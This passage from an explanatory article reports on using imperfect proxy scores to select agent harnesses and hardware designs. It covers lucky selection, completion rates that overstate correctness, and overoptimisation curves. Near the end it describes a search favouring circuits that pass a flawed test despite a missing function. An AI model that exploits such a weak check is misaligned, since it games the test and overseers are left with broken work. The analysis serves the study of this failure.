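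In one experiment, Seyoum and Mittur used eight tasks to search for new harnesses and four others to choose among them. With the chosen harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score on those four tasks rose from 0.375 to 0.725. They then ran the old and new harnesses twice on all 12 tasks. Each harness solved two tasks in each run, and the new harness's average score was 0.008 higher in one run and 0.025 lower in the other.

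If the gain of 0.35 had persisted on the four tasks and nothing else had changed, the average over all 12 would have risen by

$$0.35 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 0.12.$$

Either the gain on the four tasks mostly vanished, or losses on the other eight cancelled it. Selection on so few tasks can favor lucky results, which would explain the first possibility. The differences between the two full runs are too small to show that the harness made the model worse, so the result is a stall rather than a decline. The 12 tasks include the four used for selection, which makes the loss of the gain more striking, but the overlap also means that the full runs aren't an independent test.

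In another part of the study, Seyoum and Mittur ran three harnesses with the model Kimi K3, each five times on each of the 12 tasks. With the original harness, the model finished 34 of 60 attempts and got 17 right. With the last evolved version, it finished all 60 and got 21 right. Completed attempts rose by 76%, but correct answers rose by only 24%. Someone who used completion as the proxy would have overestimated the improvement but still picked a harness that produced more correct answers.

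One experiment clearly succeeded. On 142 tasks from CVDP, a public benchmark in which models write and repair RTL, an evolved harness raised the number of working designs from 45 to 61. The agent, which used GLM-5.2, didn't see the final functional test results while it worked on a task, but the outer search could use results from completed tasks to choose later harnesses. The models, tasks and harnesses also differ from those in the other experiments, so we can't tell from the comparison why this one succeeded.

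### An imperfect score can still help

The best reply to the Goodhart comparison is that an inaccurate proxy can still be useful. In the best-of-16 calculation, half of the apparent gain is luck, but selecting by the proxy still gives a design $1.25\sigma$ better than one chosen at random.

Even Gao and colleagues' curves partly support this reply. Their formula for the best of $n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$. Between these two distances, more optimisation makes the result worse, but it is still better than with no optimisation. A warning that a search has passed its peak is therefore a reason to stop earlier, but not necessarily to discard the score.

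Results from hardware design also support this. Verilog-Evolve's circuits became faster before the score included delay, and ChipSeek's 19% saving in Design Compiler is similar evidence from much heavier optimisation.

But the reply depends on the kind of error. An area estimate that is off by 10% in either direction makes a search less efficient. A test that accepts a circuit with a missing function can make the search choose that circuit every time it appears. More candidates then make the search's result worse, and a better correlation among ordinary designs doesn't help. In the made-up example with one such circuit in 100, an equivalence check that caught them all would raise the expected value of the best of 100 from 4.6 to 12.5.
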